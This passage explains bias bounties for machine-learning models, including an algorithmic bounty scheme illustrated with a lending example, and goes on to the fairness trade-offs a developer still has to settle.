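Outsiders may find groups that neither the developer nor its auditor thought to test. Software companies already pay people who report security flaws, and in 2021 Twitter held a similar contest to find bias in the program that cropped users' images. According to Tech Brew's *Twitter just led the first-ever "bug bounty" for AI bias* (2021), Twitter awarded $7,000 in prizes. Human judges assessed the written reports that people submitted. *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (2025) describes a contest by the US Department of Defense, in which people tested a large language model for bias using only publicly available tools.

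In a separate paper, Globus-Harris and colleagues proposed bias bounties that use an algorithm instead of judges. An outsider submits a new model and a rule that identifies the group it works better for, and the algorithm checks the improvement on held-out data. It accepts the submission if μ × Δ is large enough, where μ is the group's share of the population and Δ is the reduction in the group's error rate. It then uses the new model for members of that group and the old one for everyone else.

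Suppose an outsider notices the constant score in B, submits a rule that identifies the 200 likely repayers, and proposes lending to all of them. The lender's current decisions are wrong for 80% of these people, and the new ones would be wrong for 20%. This lowers the overall error rate by 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.06, from 26% to 20%. If the lender pays $10,000 for each percentage point, the outsider earns $60,000. The lender knows in advance that it will pay at most $260,000 in total, because the error rate cannot fall below zero.

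Requiring bounty claimants to supply a better model separates neglected groups from groups that are hard to predict. Once the scores are right, nobody can claim a bounty for B's 160 remaining repayers, because no available data distinguish them from defaulters with similar scores.

An improvement for one group can harm an overlapping group that an earlier submission had helped. When that happens, the algorithm returns the earlier group to the previous version of the model that served it better. So groups keep the gains from accepted submissions, apart from small statistical errors. This guarantee doesn't cover groups that nobody has submitted.

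The algorithm also has to prevent people from submitting guesses until one fits the held-back data by luck. The amount of data needed for this grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions, so a million submissions require about 65% more data than a thousand. But to judge even a thousand submissions reliably when the smallest improvement of interest is 0.10, the bound requires roughly 690,000 people, and halving that improvement multiplies the number by eight.

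Small groups are again at a disadvantage. If a group makes up 1% of the population, even a perfect new model for that group cannot lower the overall error rate by more than one percentage point. The algorithm might reject such a model, and an outsider who wants money would do better to study larger groups. Human judges can reward the discovery of a serious harm to a few people, but they cannot assess thousands of submissions.

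### What the developer still has to decide

After an auditor corrects the scores in the lending example, the true positive rate is still 80% in A and 50% in B. The lender has to decide whether to accept that gap, narrow it with a constraint, or pay for data that would identify more of B's repayers. Accurate scores help it predict the results of each choice, but they do not determine how much a refused repayer matters compared with a default, or who should bear the consequences of the lender's uncertainty. They also do not determine whether limited places should go to the people most likely to succeed or to those who have had the fewest opportunities.

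The developer must also decide whether the recorded outcome is the right one to predict.

Whether to buy better data depends partly on facts that a gap in error rates does not reliably reveal. In the Broward data, Black defendants had a much higher false positive rate than white defendants, but *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* reports that the model ranked Black defendants by risk slightly better than it ranked white defendants, with an AUC of 0.76 compared with 0.75. Better data about Black defendants might have made decisions more accurate, but the gap did not show that the court knew less about them. To find out where information is lacking, a lender can collect extra facts about a sample of applicants from each group and measure how much its predictions improve.
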